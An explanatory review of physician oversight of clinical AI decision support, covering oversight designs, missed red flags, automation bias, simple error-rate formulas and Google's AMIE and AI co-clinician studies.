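# Physician oversight of clinical AI decision support: how it is designed and what it catches or misses

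## Oversight designs and what counts as a missed warning sign

Physician oversight of clinical AI means that a doctor reviews, corrects or stops what a computer system does in a patient's care. Such systems now interview patients, propose diagnoses, read scans, raise alarms on hospital wards and check clinicians' notes. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output before anyone acts on it, according to BMJ (2026). In practice, the reviewing clinician's role varies a great deal. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, in its *Proposed Policy Positions*) calls "human-in-the-loop" "widely endorsed but poorly defined". AMIA also argues that having a clinician check the output is not enough, because a clinician has so little information in any one encounter.

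### Terms, with one patient as the example

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient. A program that reads a patient's chart and warns that two of his drugs interact is one example; a medical textbook does not qualify. Many newer tools use a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can converse, summarise and reason about a case. If a patient types that his back has hurt for ten days, such a tool can present questions about when the pain began and whether he has had a fever, then write up his answers for a doctor.

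The fever question matters because fever with back pain is a red flag, meaning a symptom, sign or piece of history that points to a dangerous condition and calls for urgent action or further questions. Most back pain is harmless, but in a feverish man who injects drugs it may be a sign of a spinal infection such as an epidural abscess, a pocket of pus that can press on the spinal cord and paralyse him. NEJM Journal Watch lists nine red flags for which the American College of Radiology advises further imaging, including unexplained fever and intravenous drug use.

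Red flags are imprecise signs of disease. *Red flags for the early detection of spinal infection* (Yusuf, Finucane and Selfe, 2019) reviewed 40 papers covering 2,224 infected patients, of whom 55% were reported to have fever and 9% to have injected drugs. The reviewers also aimed to measure how well red flags identify infection, but they found too few studies, partly because the disease affects only about 0.2 to 2.4 people per 100,000 each year. A missed red flag is therefore a missed reason to investigate further, and most patients who have one will not have an abscess.

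Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test, a person or a system detects. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) cites a pooled sensitivity of 0.88 for AI that reads scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. At that rate, the software misses 12 of every 100 patients with a clot. Sensitivity is easy to confuse with agreement. In the hospital system the paper studied, radiologists agreed with the AI on 97% of the scans it called clear and 84% of those it flagged. Neither figure measures how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught, because that would require knowing which readings were correct.

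An error of commission is stating or doing something wrong, such as telling a man with back pain that he has certainly strained a muscle. An error of omission is leaving out something that matters, such as never asking him about fever. *Enabling a new model for healthcare with AI co-clinician* (Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli, 2026) uses the terms this way to grade an AI's answers. Writers on automation bias often apply them to the clinician instead. In *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, commission means following wrong advice and omission means failing to act because the AI gave no prompt. It therefore helps to check whose errors a given count includes.

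Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. For example, a doctor may read a temperature of 38.5°C and still send a patient home because the triage software rated him low-risk. A missing alert can have the same effect. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on nursing, describes a novice who delays reporting a patient's slow decline because "the system did not flag anything". *MDEF-AI* proposes the name "AI omission trust" for this habit of treating a missing alert as reassurance.

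Much of the evidence on AI that talks to patients comes from simulated consultations called objective structured clinical examinations (OSCEs). Trained actors play patients, and examiners score each consultation against a checklist. For example, an actor might play the man with back pain and be told to mention the drug use only if asked. The examiners then know everything there was to find, which they can't be sure of with real patients.

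### Who acts first, and who can stop whom

The designs differ mainly in the order of events and in who holds the power to interrupt.

| Design | Who acts first | Who can stop whom |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off after the fact | The AI completes its work with the patient | A physician edits, authorises or refuses the result before it reaches the patient |
| Live monitoring | The AI talks with the patient | A physician follows the conversation and can halt it |
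| AI as first opinion | The AI answers before the clinician has formed a view | The clinician decides and can disregard the AI |
| AI as second opinion | The clinician forms a view, then consults the AI | The clinician decides and can keep or revise that view |
| AI as checker | The clinician does the work | The AI can warn; the clinician decides whether to change anything |
| AI that allocates cases | The AI sorts cases among human readers | Readers can overrule the AI only on cases that reach them |
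| Autonomous use | The AI decides | No clinician reviews the case before the decision takes effect |

In after-the-fact oversight, the physician reviews the case after the AI's conversation with the patient but before treatment. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of AMIE, Google's diagnostic interviewer, that gives the patient no diagnosis until a physician has approved one. This takes less of the physician's time than live monitoring because they don't have to sit through the interview, but if they think of another question, the patient has already gone.

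With a checker, such as AI Consult in Kenya, the software reviews the clinician. The Radiological Society of North America's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) summarises an editorial by Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol, who would let some practices use an AI that clears normal images by itself and passes only the abnormal ones to a radiologist. This is allocation, but for the patients whose images the AI clears, it is also autonomous use. They argue for dividing the work this way because radiologists who share every image with an AI "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves".

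Real products combine these designs. The embolism software that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied moved flagged scans to the top of the radiologists' queue and attached a bright orange alert, so it both set the reading order and provided a first opinion. Radiologists still read the unflagged scans.

Fully autonomous systems exist for narrow tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes of software that looks for retinal damage. The software reached 87.2% sensitivity with no specialist re-reading the images at the point of care. Hospital staff may still audit an autonomous system's decisions later, which *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls "human-on-the-loop". An audit can improve care for later patients but may come too late for the patient whose case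 is audited. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, place one of the main boundaries of their five-level autonomy scale at the point where a person no longer has to authorise each action.

The same boundary helps define "teammate" and "replacement", which people in this debate often use loosely. An AI is a supervised teammate when a clinician can stop or change its decision in each case before the decision takes effect. It is a replacement for a given task when its decisions can take effect without a clinician's involvement. The commentary *Beyond autonomy* (2026) argues that medicine needs "AI teammates, not AI doctors", but accepts autonomy for low-risk, high-volume work such as reporting normal chest X-rays. This position makes sense only if the two words describe an AI's role in a particular task. For example, an AI could replace the person who reads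 a retinal photograph and remain a teammate to the doctor who treats the eye.

A doctor's formal power to oversee an AI system can also have little effect in practice. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that names four things a reviewer needs: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. Sánchez points out that a doctor can satisfy a human-in-the-loop rule by countersigning a recommendation without examining it. If the doctor approves every recommendation this way, the AI has in effect replaced the doctor as far as patient safety is concerned.

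### Three ways to lose a warning sign

Nobody may ask about a warning sign, such as injected drug use, so it never enters the record. The sign may be recorded but not recognised, as when a note lists both fever and injected drug use but gives a diagnosis of muscle strain. Or someone may recognise the sign but not act on it, so the patient never gets a scan.

Clinicians missed warning signs long before AI. For *Errors in Diagnosis of Spinal Epidural Abscesses* (2017), two physicians reviewed 250 patient records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They confirmed 119 new abscesses and judged that in 66 of these cases clinicians had missed a chance to evaluate a red flag properly or in time. Those 66 patients waited a median of 12 days for the diagnosis, compared with 4 days for the others. In 57 of the 66 cases, clinicians had not evaluated an unexplained fever. In 60, the errors involved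 a breakdown in the encounter between patient and clinician, including failures to gather information or put it together. Chart reviews find red flags that somebody wrote down, so they probably undercount cases in which clinicians failed to ask the relevant questions.

Single cases show the other losses more clearly. In *Missed Spinal Epidural Abscess*, a case study for a malpractice insurer, Swift describes a 38-year-old man, a known user of intravenous drugs, who came to an emergency department with shoulder and back pain. The staff diagnosed a strained back, gave him morphine and discharged him. Four days later he could not feel his legs. The warning signs seem to have been available but not recognised. In a case on AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, a hospital sent a severely ill man home although tests on his spinal fluid suggested bacterial infection. It is hard to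 tell from outside whether someone understood that result and failed to act, or nobody understood it. The distinction matters for design because a second reader can help with recognition, whereas a failure to act calls for someone with the authority and time to order a scan.

A reviewer who sees only a summary is in the worst position to catch a warning sign when nobody asked about it. Suppose the AI never asked the man about drug use, and its summary reads "back pain for ten days, no injury, no numbness." Those statements are true and consistent, so the reviewer has to notice that drug use is missing, even though summaries are meant to leave things out. The reviewer may also be unable to tell whether the man denied using drugs or was never asked. A sign that was recorded but not recognised is far easier to catch, provided the summary keeps it, because the reviewer can see the words "fever"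 and "injects heroin".

A full transcript helps because a reviewer can check whether a question was missed, though this takes time. Only the patient can supply the missing answer, so being able to reopen the conversation matters more here than being able to edit the note. The physicians in the study by Vedadi and colleagues had both the transcript and the option of a follow-up consultation. A physician monitoring live can step in while the patient is still there. An AI checker that works from the clinician's note has the same limitation as a physician working from a summary, because it cannot flag a fever that the clinician never asked about.

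### Two formulas

Some simple arithmetic shows what a reviewer adds. For warning signs:

*Warning signs still missed = AI's miss rate × (1 − share of misses the reviewer catches)*

If an AI misses 30 of every 100 warning signs and the reviewer catches 40% of those, 18 still get through (30 × 0.60). If an improved AI misses only 20, but the reviewer trusts it more and catches just 10% of those, 18 still get through (20 × 0.90), so patients don't benefit from the improvement.

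Researchers have to measure the catch share with the AI switched on, because how well clinicians do without it can be a poor guide. Sánchez reports an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. If the AI missed 30 cases, a catch share of 71% would leave about 9 uncaught, and a catch share of 39% would leave about 18. The experiment was small and its test set deliberately included many errors, so the size of the drop may be different in a clinic.

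The second formula counts harm that the reviewer does as well as good:

*Accuracy after review = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c*

Here *a* is the AI's accuracy, *s* is the share of its right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones, and *c* is the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects. If *a* = 0.90 and *s* = 0.05, then in 100 cases the reviewer makes 4.5 of the 90 right answers wrong. Review improves accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more than 4.5 of the 10 wrong answers, so *c* must exceed 0.45. Accuracy rises to 91.5% if the reviewer corrects 60% of the errors, but falls to 88.5% if the reviewer corrects only 30%.

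In general, the break-even point is *c* = *as*/(1 − *a*), which rises steeply as the AI improves. With *s* still at 0.05, a reviewer must correct about 12% of the AI's errors to break even when the AI is right 70% of the time, and 95% of them when it is right 95% of the time. At 99% accuracy, even correcting every error would not be enough unless the reviewer also spoiled fewer right answers. This is one possible explanation for why AI alone can outperform clinicians with access to the same AI on complex reasoning tasks, a finding central to the argument of *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in BMJ Digital Health & AI.

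The main omission in both formulas is that the AI and the reviewer may fail on the same cases. Suppose that of 100 warning signs, the AI alone would miss 30 and the clinician alone would miss 20. If their failures are unrelated, they both miss about 6. If the AI misses every sign the clinician misses, they both miss 20. If they never miss the same sign, at least one of them catches all 100. The separate miss rates are the same in all three situations, so they cannot predict how many signs the pair will miss, even if the AI does not change how the clinician performs. Sánchez suggests that people and machines fail in different ways, but presents much of that comparison as a proposal still to be tested. Some overlap seems likely when a disease does not match its textbook description. In *Diagnostic Delays Are Common, and Classic Presentations Are Rare*, 323 of 457 patients with a spinal epidural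 abscess had a possible delay in diagnosis. A doctor and a language model could plausibly both miss an abscess without fever.

The formulas also have smaller gaps. The one for missed signs assumes that the reviewer never deletes a correct warning, and it ignores false alarms and the time they take. The accuracy formula gives an overlooked abscess the same weight as an unnecessary scan. Neither formula accounts for whether anyone acts on a corrected answer. *s* and *c* are averages over reviewers who may behave very differently and change with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found some radiologists who rejected half of the clots the AI flagged and others who accepted nearly all of them. Overall, rejections fell from 30% in the first year to 12% in the second. The radiologists may have learned when the software was right, or they may have stopped questioning it. The researchers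 say their data fit either explanation.

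## AMIE: physician sign-off after an AI interview, and live monitoring during one

Google has tried both physician sign-off after the interview and live monitoring with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). In a simulated trial that it released in July 2025, physicians reviewed interviews that AMIE had already finished. In a Boston clinic between April and November 2025, physicians watched AMIE interview real patients and could stop it at any moment. The two studies used different versions of AMIE and measured different things, so they can't establish which design is safer, but they give fairly concrete evidence of how each kind of reviewer handles an AI's mistakes.

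### An interviewer that may not give advice

The simulated trial used "guardrailed" AMIE, which may question patients but must leave individualised medical advice to a physician. Vedadi and colleagues define this advice as a diagnosis for a particular patient or a recommendation that fits that patient's needs, such as a drug, a test, a referral or a change of diet.

The interview has three phases. In the first, AMIE takes a general history: the main complaint, how it developed, other symptoms, past illnesses, medicines, and family and social circumstances. Before each reply, it updates a running summary of the patient and uses it to decide whether to keep asking questions. It moves on when it has enough information for a first differential diagnosis (a ranked list of conditions that might explain the symptoms) or reaches the turn limit.

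In the second phase, AMIE updates its list of possible diagnoses at every turn and picks questions that would help distinguish between them. If muscle strain and spinal infection were both on the list for a man with back pain, a question about fever would help to tell them apart. Medical schools teach doctors to take a history in a similar way, and the method has the same weakness for both, because neither AMIE nor a doctor using it will ask questions aimed at a disease that never makes the list.

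In the third phase, AMIE reads its summary back to the patient, asks whether anything is wrong or missing, invites questions, and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.

A separate guardrail agent screens every reply for medical advice before the patient sees it. Google added it because a model tuned to be helpful may still give advice, despite instructions not to, when a worried patient presses for a diagnosis. If the agent detects advice, it rewrites the reply, making at most three attempts per turn so that the patient isn't left waiting. To tune the agent, Google had three medical students label 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE conversations. The students agreed with one another 80% of the time, which suggests that it isn't always clear what counts as advice. Measured against Google's final labels, the screening prompt was about 96% accurate. In one simulated consultation,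 a patient asked whether her stomach trouble could be cancer, and AMIE replied that it understood the worry but could not discuss specific possibilities.

The guardrail agent checks only for advice, so it protects against one kind of error of commission. No separate component checks whether the interview has skipped an important question.

### The note and the physician's screen

After the interview, a third agent writes the case up as a SOAP note, a format doctors have used for decades. The letters stand for Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (measurements, examination findings and test results), Assessment (the differential and the reasons for it) and Plan (tests, treatments, referrals and follow-up). The agent writes the first two parts from the transcript, then uses them and the transcript to write the assessment and plan. It then drafts a plain-language message to the patient.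 If the transcript has no information for a heading, such as allergies, the agent enters "N/A".

The overseeing physician reads all this in the "clinician cockpit", a screen Google designed with ten outpatient physicians. The transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physicians in the design sessions all wanted easy access to the transcript, partly to check which symptoms the patient had confirmed or denied. The overseer can edit every part of the note and the draft message. Nothing reaches the patient until the overseer either sends the message or, if the information isn't good enough, asks for a follow-up consultation.

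### The simulated trial

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement in an OSCE with 60 scenarios, choosing harder-than-average conditions so that a reviewer would have work to do. Patient actors played each scenario three times by text: once with AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians (PCPs), and once with one of ten nurse practitioners (NPs) or ten physician assistants (PAs), who diagnose and treat patients but are not doctors. All 40 clinicians worked under AMIE's restrictions. They took a history, gave no advice, and wrote a SOAP note and a draft message for someone else to approve.

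Twenty PCPs with more experience, a median of 12 years in practice, then served as overseers. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had done the interview, and they were told to act as though they would be responsible for the outcome. Nineteen other PCPs graded the interviews, the notes before and after editing, and the overseers' decisions.

| Measure | Guardrailed AMIE | Early-career PCPs | NPs and PAs |
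|---|---|---|---|
| Red-flag questions covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Interviews without individualised advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overseer's decision judged appropriate | 50.0% | 40.0% | 28.3% |
| Overall quality after oversight judged favourable | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

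AMIE did better than both groups of clinicians on nearly everything. It included the right diagnosis anywhere in its list in 91.7% of scenarios. The diagnostic accuracy figures need some caution because they come from an automated grader that runs on the same Gemini model as AMIE, although the human graders also preferred AMIE's differentials. Management was much weaker. AMIE's plans contained only 38.5% of the steps in the answer key, and the clinicians' plans contained about a third.

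Only one grader judged whether each interview broke the guardrail against giving advice. The graders found that none of AMIE's interviews "definitely" contained advice, compared with 15% of the PCPs' and 5% of the NPs' and PAs'. The borderline cases were mild. In one, AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. In a clearer breach, a PCP told a pregnant patient on epilepsy medicine that she would have blood tests, which no overseer had yet approved.

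Each scenario came with a checklist of ten red-flag questions. Across 60 scenarios, AMIE covered about 385 of the 600 questions (64.2%) and left about 215 unasked. The percentage is more useful for comparing groups, and for measuring how many omissions an overseer could in principle have noticed, than as an estimate of AMIE's sensitivity for dangerous disease, which it is not. Vedadi and colleagues point out that nobody expects a good clinician to ask all ten questions, and that the checklists have no pass mark.

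A large problem with the comparison between groups, which the researchers raise repeatedly, is that the clinicians were doing an unfamiliar job. Doctors learn to connect history-taking with diagnosis and to tell patients what they think. Here they had to hold back their conclusions while interviewing patients by text, with no examination and no training in the procedure. The NPs and PAs also had more years of experience than the PCPs, which may partly explain why they did better. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, write that the workflow probably underestimates clinicians' abilities significantly, and that nobody should take the results to mean AMIE is superior to them. The trial compares AMIE plus an overseer with clinicians plus an overseer, inside a system that Google built around AMIE. It had no group of doctors who saw patients in the ordinary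 way, so it cannot show how either pair would compare with a normal appointment.

The lack of an ordinary appointment for comparison also makes the time saving harder to judge. Overseeing an AMIE interview took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation, but the consultation times come from an earlier Google study in which PCPs typed to patient actors. Typing is slow, so the saving against a spoken appointment could be smaller. Within the trial, AMIE's cases took slightly longer to oversee than the clinicians' cases, probably because its notes were much longer. The seven overseers interviewed afterwards described the editing as mentally demanding.

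### What the overseers' edits did

The graders saw each note before and after the physician edited it, so the trial can compare AMIE alone with AMIE plus a physician. Few studies of AI oversight allow that comparison. The physicians' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios (6.7%), made them worse in 13 (21.7%) and left their quality unchanged in 43 (71.7%).

The same overseers helped the human interviewers more. Their edits improved the diagnoses in 20% of the PCPs' scenarios and about 17% of the NPs' and PAs'. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that this could be regression towards the mean, since a weaker set of diagnoses has more room to improve and less room to get worse. The break-even formula is consistent with this explanation. At AMIE's 81.7% accuracy, overseers had to correct its wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which they spoiled its right ones just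 to break even.

There are also reasons to doubt that 13 patients would have been worse off. Graders scored the differential against an answer key, so a shorter list of diagnoses can lose marks without changing what happens to the patient. Overseers often shortened AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting the reasons it gave for each diagnosis, and some tailored the note to other readers, such as the patient or a billing department. The graders may also have had a different clinic in mind. However, the finding is hard to dismiss entirely, because the overseers themselves thought about 40% of the sections they reviewed needed a clinically significant change, yet independent physicians found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or the plans.

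Some edits probably made patients safer. Overseers often added an escalation, meaning a move to more urgent care or a face-to-face assessment, or an investigation that the plan lacked. Editing improved the follow-up recommendations but worsened AMIE's choice of investigations, which was good to begin with. Escalation was a weakness for AMIE. One note that Google used to illustrate the cockpit did not mention that the patient might need admission to hospital. In every group, graders found several scenarios where the plan lacked an escalation the patient needed, and very few where it included an unnecessary one.

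From their reading of the cases, Vedadi and colleagues also report that overseers consistently corrected confabulations, statements in the notes with no basis in the interview. This is plausible, since a reviewer with the transcript can check the note against what the patient typed. AMIE's notes contained confabulations at a rate of 12.5%, while the PCPs misremembered things at a rate of 21%, and the NPs and PAs at 14.3%. Most of these errors were minor. In one that could have mattered, AMIE lost track of a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, the classic symptom of an inflamed gallbladder, and then argued that the lack of such pain made that diagnosis less likely.

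Graders thought the overseer had made an appropriate decision in only half of AMIE's scenarios. In 43.3%, they thought the overseer had not edited the message to the patient appropriately, and in 6.7% that there wasn't enough information to decide. AMIE and a physician together got the best marks in the trial, but this seems to be mostly because of AMIE's interview and notes.

### Can a reviewer notice a question that nobody asked?

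Questions that AMIE failed to ask are harder to spot than details it invented, and the trial did not directly measure how often overseers noticed a missing question. The completeness scores don't measure this either, because graders were told to judge each note only against the interview. A note that left out fever because AMIE never asked about it could still get full marks for completeness.

Follow-up requests provide some indirect evidence, because overseers could get an answer from the patient only by requesting a follow-up consultation. For AMIE's interviews, they requested one in just 4 of 60 scenarios. If the 215 or so unasked questions were spread evenly across the scenarios, those four follow-ups could have covered about 14 of them. The other 200 or so would have stayed unasked, whether or not the overseer had noticed them.

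This may be less serious than it sounds. Many of the unasked questions would have drawn a harmless "no". A physician can also work around a gap without going back to the patient, by ordering a test that would settle the matter or adding a warning ("if you develop a fever, go to hospital"). The independent graders, who had the answer key, also thought the information was insufficient in only four scenarios. In interviews, the overseers complained that the cockpit gave them too few choices. They wanted to be able to phone the patient, book tests or call an ambulance, and might have pursued more gaps if a quick call had been possible. Some said they would always need to verify certain red flags themselves.

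In one scenario, a 47-year-old woman has burning stomach pain and has vomited twice. AMIE covered food, appetite, weight, bowel movements, past illnesses, medicines, family history, alcohol and the dose of her heartburn tablets, but did not ask what the vomit looked like. When it read its summary back and asked if it had missed anything, she said she had seen what looked like coffee grounds both times, which suggests bleeding in the stomach or nearby. AMIE added this to the note and proposed an urgent endoscopy, and the overseer added a warning about when to go straight to hospital.

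The NP or PA who interviewed the same character asked whether there was any blood in her stool or vomit. In response, she reported the coffee-ground vomit and also black, tarry stools, another sign of bleeding. AMIE's summary to the patient did not mention the stools.

In AMIE's interview, the patient caught the omission because the third phase gave her an opening. That phase was well designed, but it depends on the patient suspecting that the detail matters. This patient, played by an actor, said it had been worrying her. A man who injects heroin is unlikely to mention the drug use unprompted at the end of a conversation about his back. If the woman had kept quiet, the overseer would have read about burning pain, two episodes of vomiting, weight loss and occasional ibuprofen for headaches, and would have had to think of blood unaided. Many doctors would, but they would be relying on memory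 while editing a long note that already seems complete.

The "N/A" entries are a partial remedy because they show an overseer when a whole heading, such as allergies or surgical history, is empty. AMIE often left the entire Objective section empty, although the actors could have reported a temperature, pulse or blood pressure if asked. The clinicians did better on that section. An overseer could see from the blank that nobody had taken the back-pain patient's temperature. But the note's structure would not have drawn attention to a missing question about injected drugs, because "social history" would have contained something else, such as his job or his smoking.

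The share of unasked questions that sign-off catches is unknown. An experiment could measure it by giving overseers transcripts that lack a decisive question and counting how many ask for it. Google's later AI co-clinician also missed red flags, so such omissions are not limited to guardrailed AMIE.

### Watching the conversation live in Boston

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients in Boston, with a physician present throughout. It recruited adults who had booked an urgent appointment at a large primary care practice belonging to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Up to five days before the appointment, each patient had a text conversation with AMIE from home. Their clinician then received the transcript and a summary.

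This version of AMIE had no guardrail against discussing diagnoses. After taking the history, it gave patients a list of possible explanations and, if they asked, possible next steps, worded as things to raise with their clinician. Live monitoring made practical sense because an error could reach the patient immediately, before anyone could review the transcript.

Seven board-certified internists shared the job of "AI supervisor". The supervisor joined a video call, watched the patient's shared screen with their own camera off, and had instructions to interrupt in any of four circumstances:

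- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant emotional distress because of the interaction with the AI
- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement
- a request from the patient to stop

Right after the chat, the supervisor rejoined the call for a debrief to answer questions, clear up confusion and correct any errors AMIE had made. The researchers piloted the protocol with ten patients, paused to read everything, and continued without changing it.

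In 100 completed conversations, no supervisor stopped AMIE. Three times, a supervisor spoke to the patient, either during the chat or at the end. One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, and the patient turned out not to have one. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's statement that an operation the patient had already had was still to come.

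Two of those three interventions filled gaps and one corrected something false, though these numbers are very small. If live monitoring handles warning signs better than sign-off, it probably does so by filling gaps like these during the interview.

The study has since passed peer review. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced its publication in October 2026. The number of corrections is less certain than the number of stops. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats, twice the count in the earlier preprint, and noted one made-up statement. Three corrections in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of about 0.6% to 8.5%, so the two counts don't conflict much as estimates of how often a supervisor would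 need to speak up.

### What zero stops in 100 allows

No stops in 100 conversations doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose every conversation has the same probability *p* of needing a stop. The chance of seeing none in 100 is then (1 − *p*)^100. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set that chance to 5%:

*(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295*

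The Boston result is therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. This estimate uses the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit at roughly 3/*n* when there are no events in *n* trials. At that limit, as many as 300 of 10,000 such conversations in a health system could need stopping. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 conversations in a row without a stop.

The limit is even looser for each version of AMIE alone. After 50 encounters the system had become slow, and the researchers replaced its underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each half of the study, taken separately, is consistent with a true rate of up to about 5.8%.

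The calculation also applies only to patients like those in the study. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints, and they required English and a laptop or desktop computer, so the participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent-care patients. None of the participants needed to go to an emergency department, so the study did not test whether AMIE would recognise a real patient who did, which is the most important case for red flags.

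Screening also missed two patients, one with a pregnancy-related concern and the other with a mental health concern, which emerged only after they had started talking to AMIE. In both cases, the reason for the visit in the clinic's records did not match what the patient wanted to discuss. With a physician watching, this was an administrative matter. A clinic that used AMIE unsupervised and relied on the booking system to screen out such patients would have to expect some to get through.

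Finally, the supervisor could stop a conversation only after noticing a problem. If AMIE failed to ask about a warning sign and the supervisor didn't think of it either, the conversation counted as uneventful. The researchers read patients' records eight weeks later to establish diagnoses, but did not report how many warning signs AMIE and the supervisor had both missed. The patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have made them better behaved than they would be alone, and probably less likely to argue with AMIE about something they had read online.

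Live monitoring takes up a physician for the length of every chat and then another clinician for the appointment, so it saves nobody time. The screen-sharing also excluded patients who only had a phone. Brodeur and colleagues present live monitoring as a gold standard for research. Mo, a chatbot from the French company Alan described by Vedadi and colleagues, is one compromise between watching everything live and reading it all later. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit a reply or take over, and the patient can usually still be reached.

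### Clinicians who read the AI's list before the visit

The clinicians who saw the Boston patients were a second layer of oversight. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses contained the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases (90%). It was among AMIE's first three suggestions in 75% of cases and first in 56%. Physicians who didn't know the source of each plan found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

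The comparison is between AMIE and clinicians who had AMIE's help, because the clinicians could read AMIE's transcript as well as examine the patient and open the medical record. The 90% figure may also slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis. The diagnosis in those cases was a clinician's best judgement, often that of the clinician who had received AMIE's list. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in these cases than in the 46 with a confirming test, although the difference was not significant.

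The second layer was often absent. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they'd had no chance to read the transcript or summary before the visit. Staff had to move the file into secure storage and email it, and it didn't always arrive in time. In the other 44 surveys, clinicians found the material helpful in 75% of cases and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57%. Some supervisors warned that clinicians might rely on AMIE too much or fixate on its first suggestion.

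A much larger trial in China looked for signs of this. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals to use a chatbot called PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it before seeing one of 111 specialists. PreA takes a history in about three and a half minutes and writes a report with suggested diagnoses and tests. Nobody monitored the chats for safety or signed off the report. The specialist was the only check, and spent an average of 15 seconds reading the report. Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who used PreA alone, at 3.14 minutes against 4.41.

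To discourage copying, Tao and colleagues had specialists read the report on the patient's phone, where they could not paste from it into their notes. The researchers then tested whether a classifier could tell the notes of patients who had used PreA from those of patients who had not. It did hardly better than chance, with an F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) of 0.57. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's assessments.

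This is decent evidence that specialists didn't copy PreA's text wholesale, but much weaker evidence about whether they accepted its conclusions. A classifier couldn't detect the influence on a specialist who read "probable gastritis" on a phone, agreed without much thought and wrote "gastritis" in the usual shorthand, especially if most such patients are diagnosed with gastritis anyway. Specialists' diagnoses matched PreA's in about two-thirds of the cases that the researchers compared, and openly disagreed in very few. In most of the rest, the specialist had written nothing down. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for making decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features, so the suggestions probably had some effect. The specialists may have been right to agree, but the trial didn't record how often PreA was wrong and the doctor noticed. Experiments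 with deliberately wrong AI advice set out to measure that.

AMIE still lacks a trial with a control group of real patients. In February 2026, Schaekermann and Chen announced one with Included Health, a US provider of virtual care, in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. The plan was to recruit consenting patients across the country and compare AI-supported care with standard practice, starting once an ethics board had approved the trial. Google does not appear to have reported any enrolment or results since. Schaekermann and Chen did not give a sample size or say whether a physician would watch the conversations, sign them off afterwards or do neither.

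## Google's AI co-clinician: a proposed teammate and its missed red flags

In April 2026, Google DeepMind proposed "triadic care", in which AI agents help patients directly while the patients' physician keeps clinical authority. Karthikesalingam and colleagues announced the idea together with AI co-clinician, a research system that would serve as the AI in this arrangement. They present triadic care as a hypothesis about how medicine will develop, and connect it to the World Health Organization's forecast of a global shortage of more than 10 million health workers by 2030. They do not specify when the physician would check the AI's work or what the physician would see, so the proposal is compatible with both live monitoring and sign-off after the fact.

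In the main study of the system, no physician supervised the AI. The AI and a group of primary care physicians separately saw the same simulated patients, and the physicians did better, particularly at asking about red flags. Google concluded that such systems are currently best used to support practitioners. That may well be right, but it doesn't follow from the study, which didn't test the AI in that role.

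### A Talker and a Planner

AI co-clinician consults with patients by live video, using two LLM-based agents. The Talker talks with the patient and responds to what it sees and hears, such as laboured breathing. The Planner runs in the background, where it tracks the symptoms so far, the possible diagnoses and the questions still to ask, and sends the Talker instructions. Google split the job because a single agent struggled to both reply quickly and reason at length.

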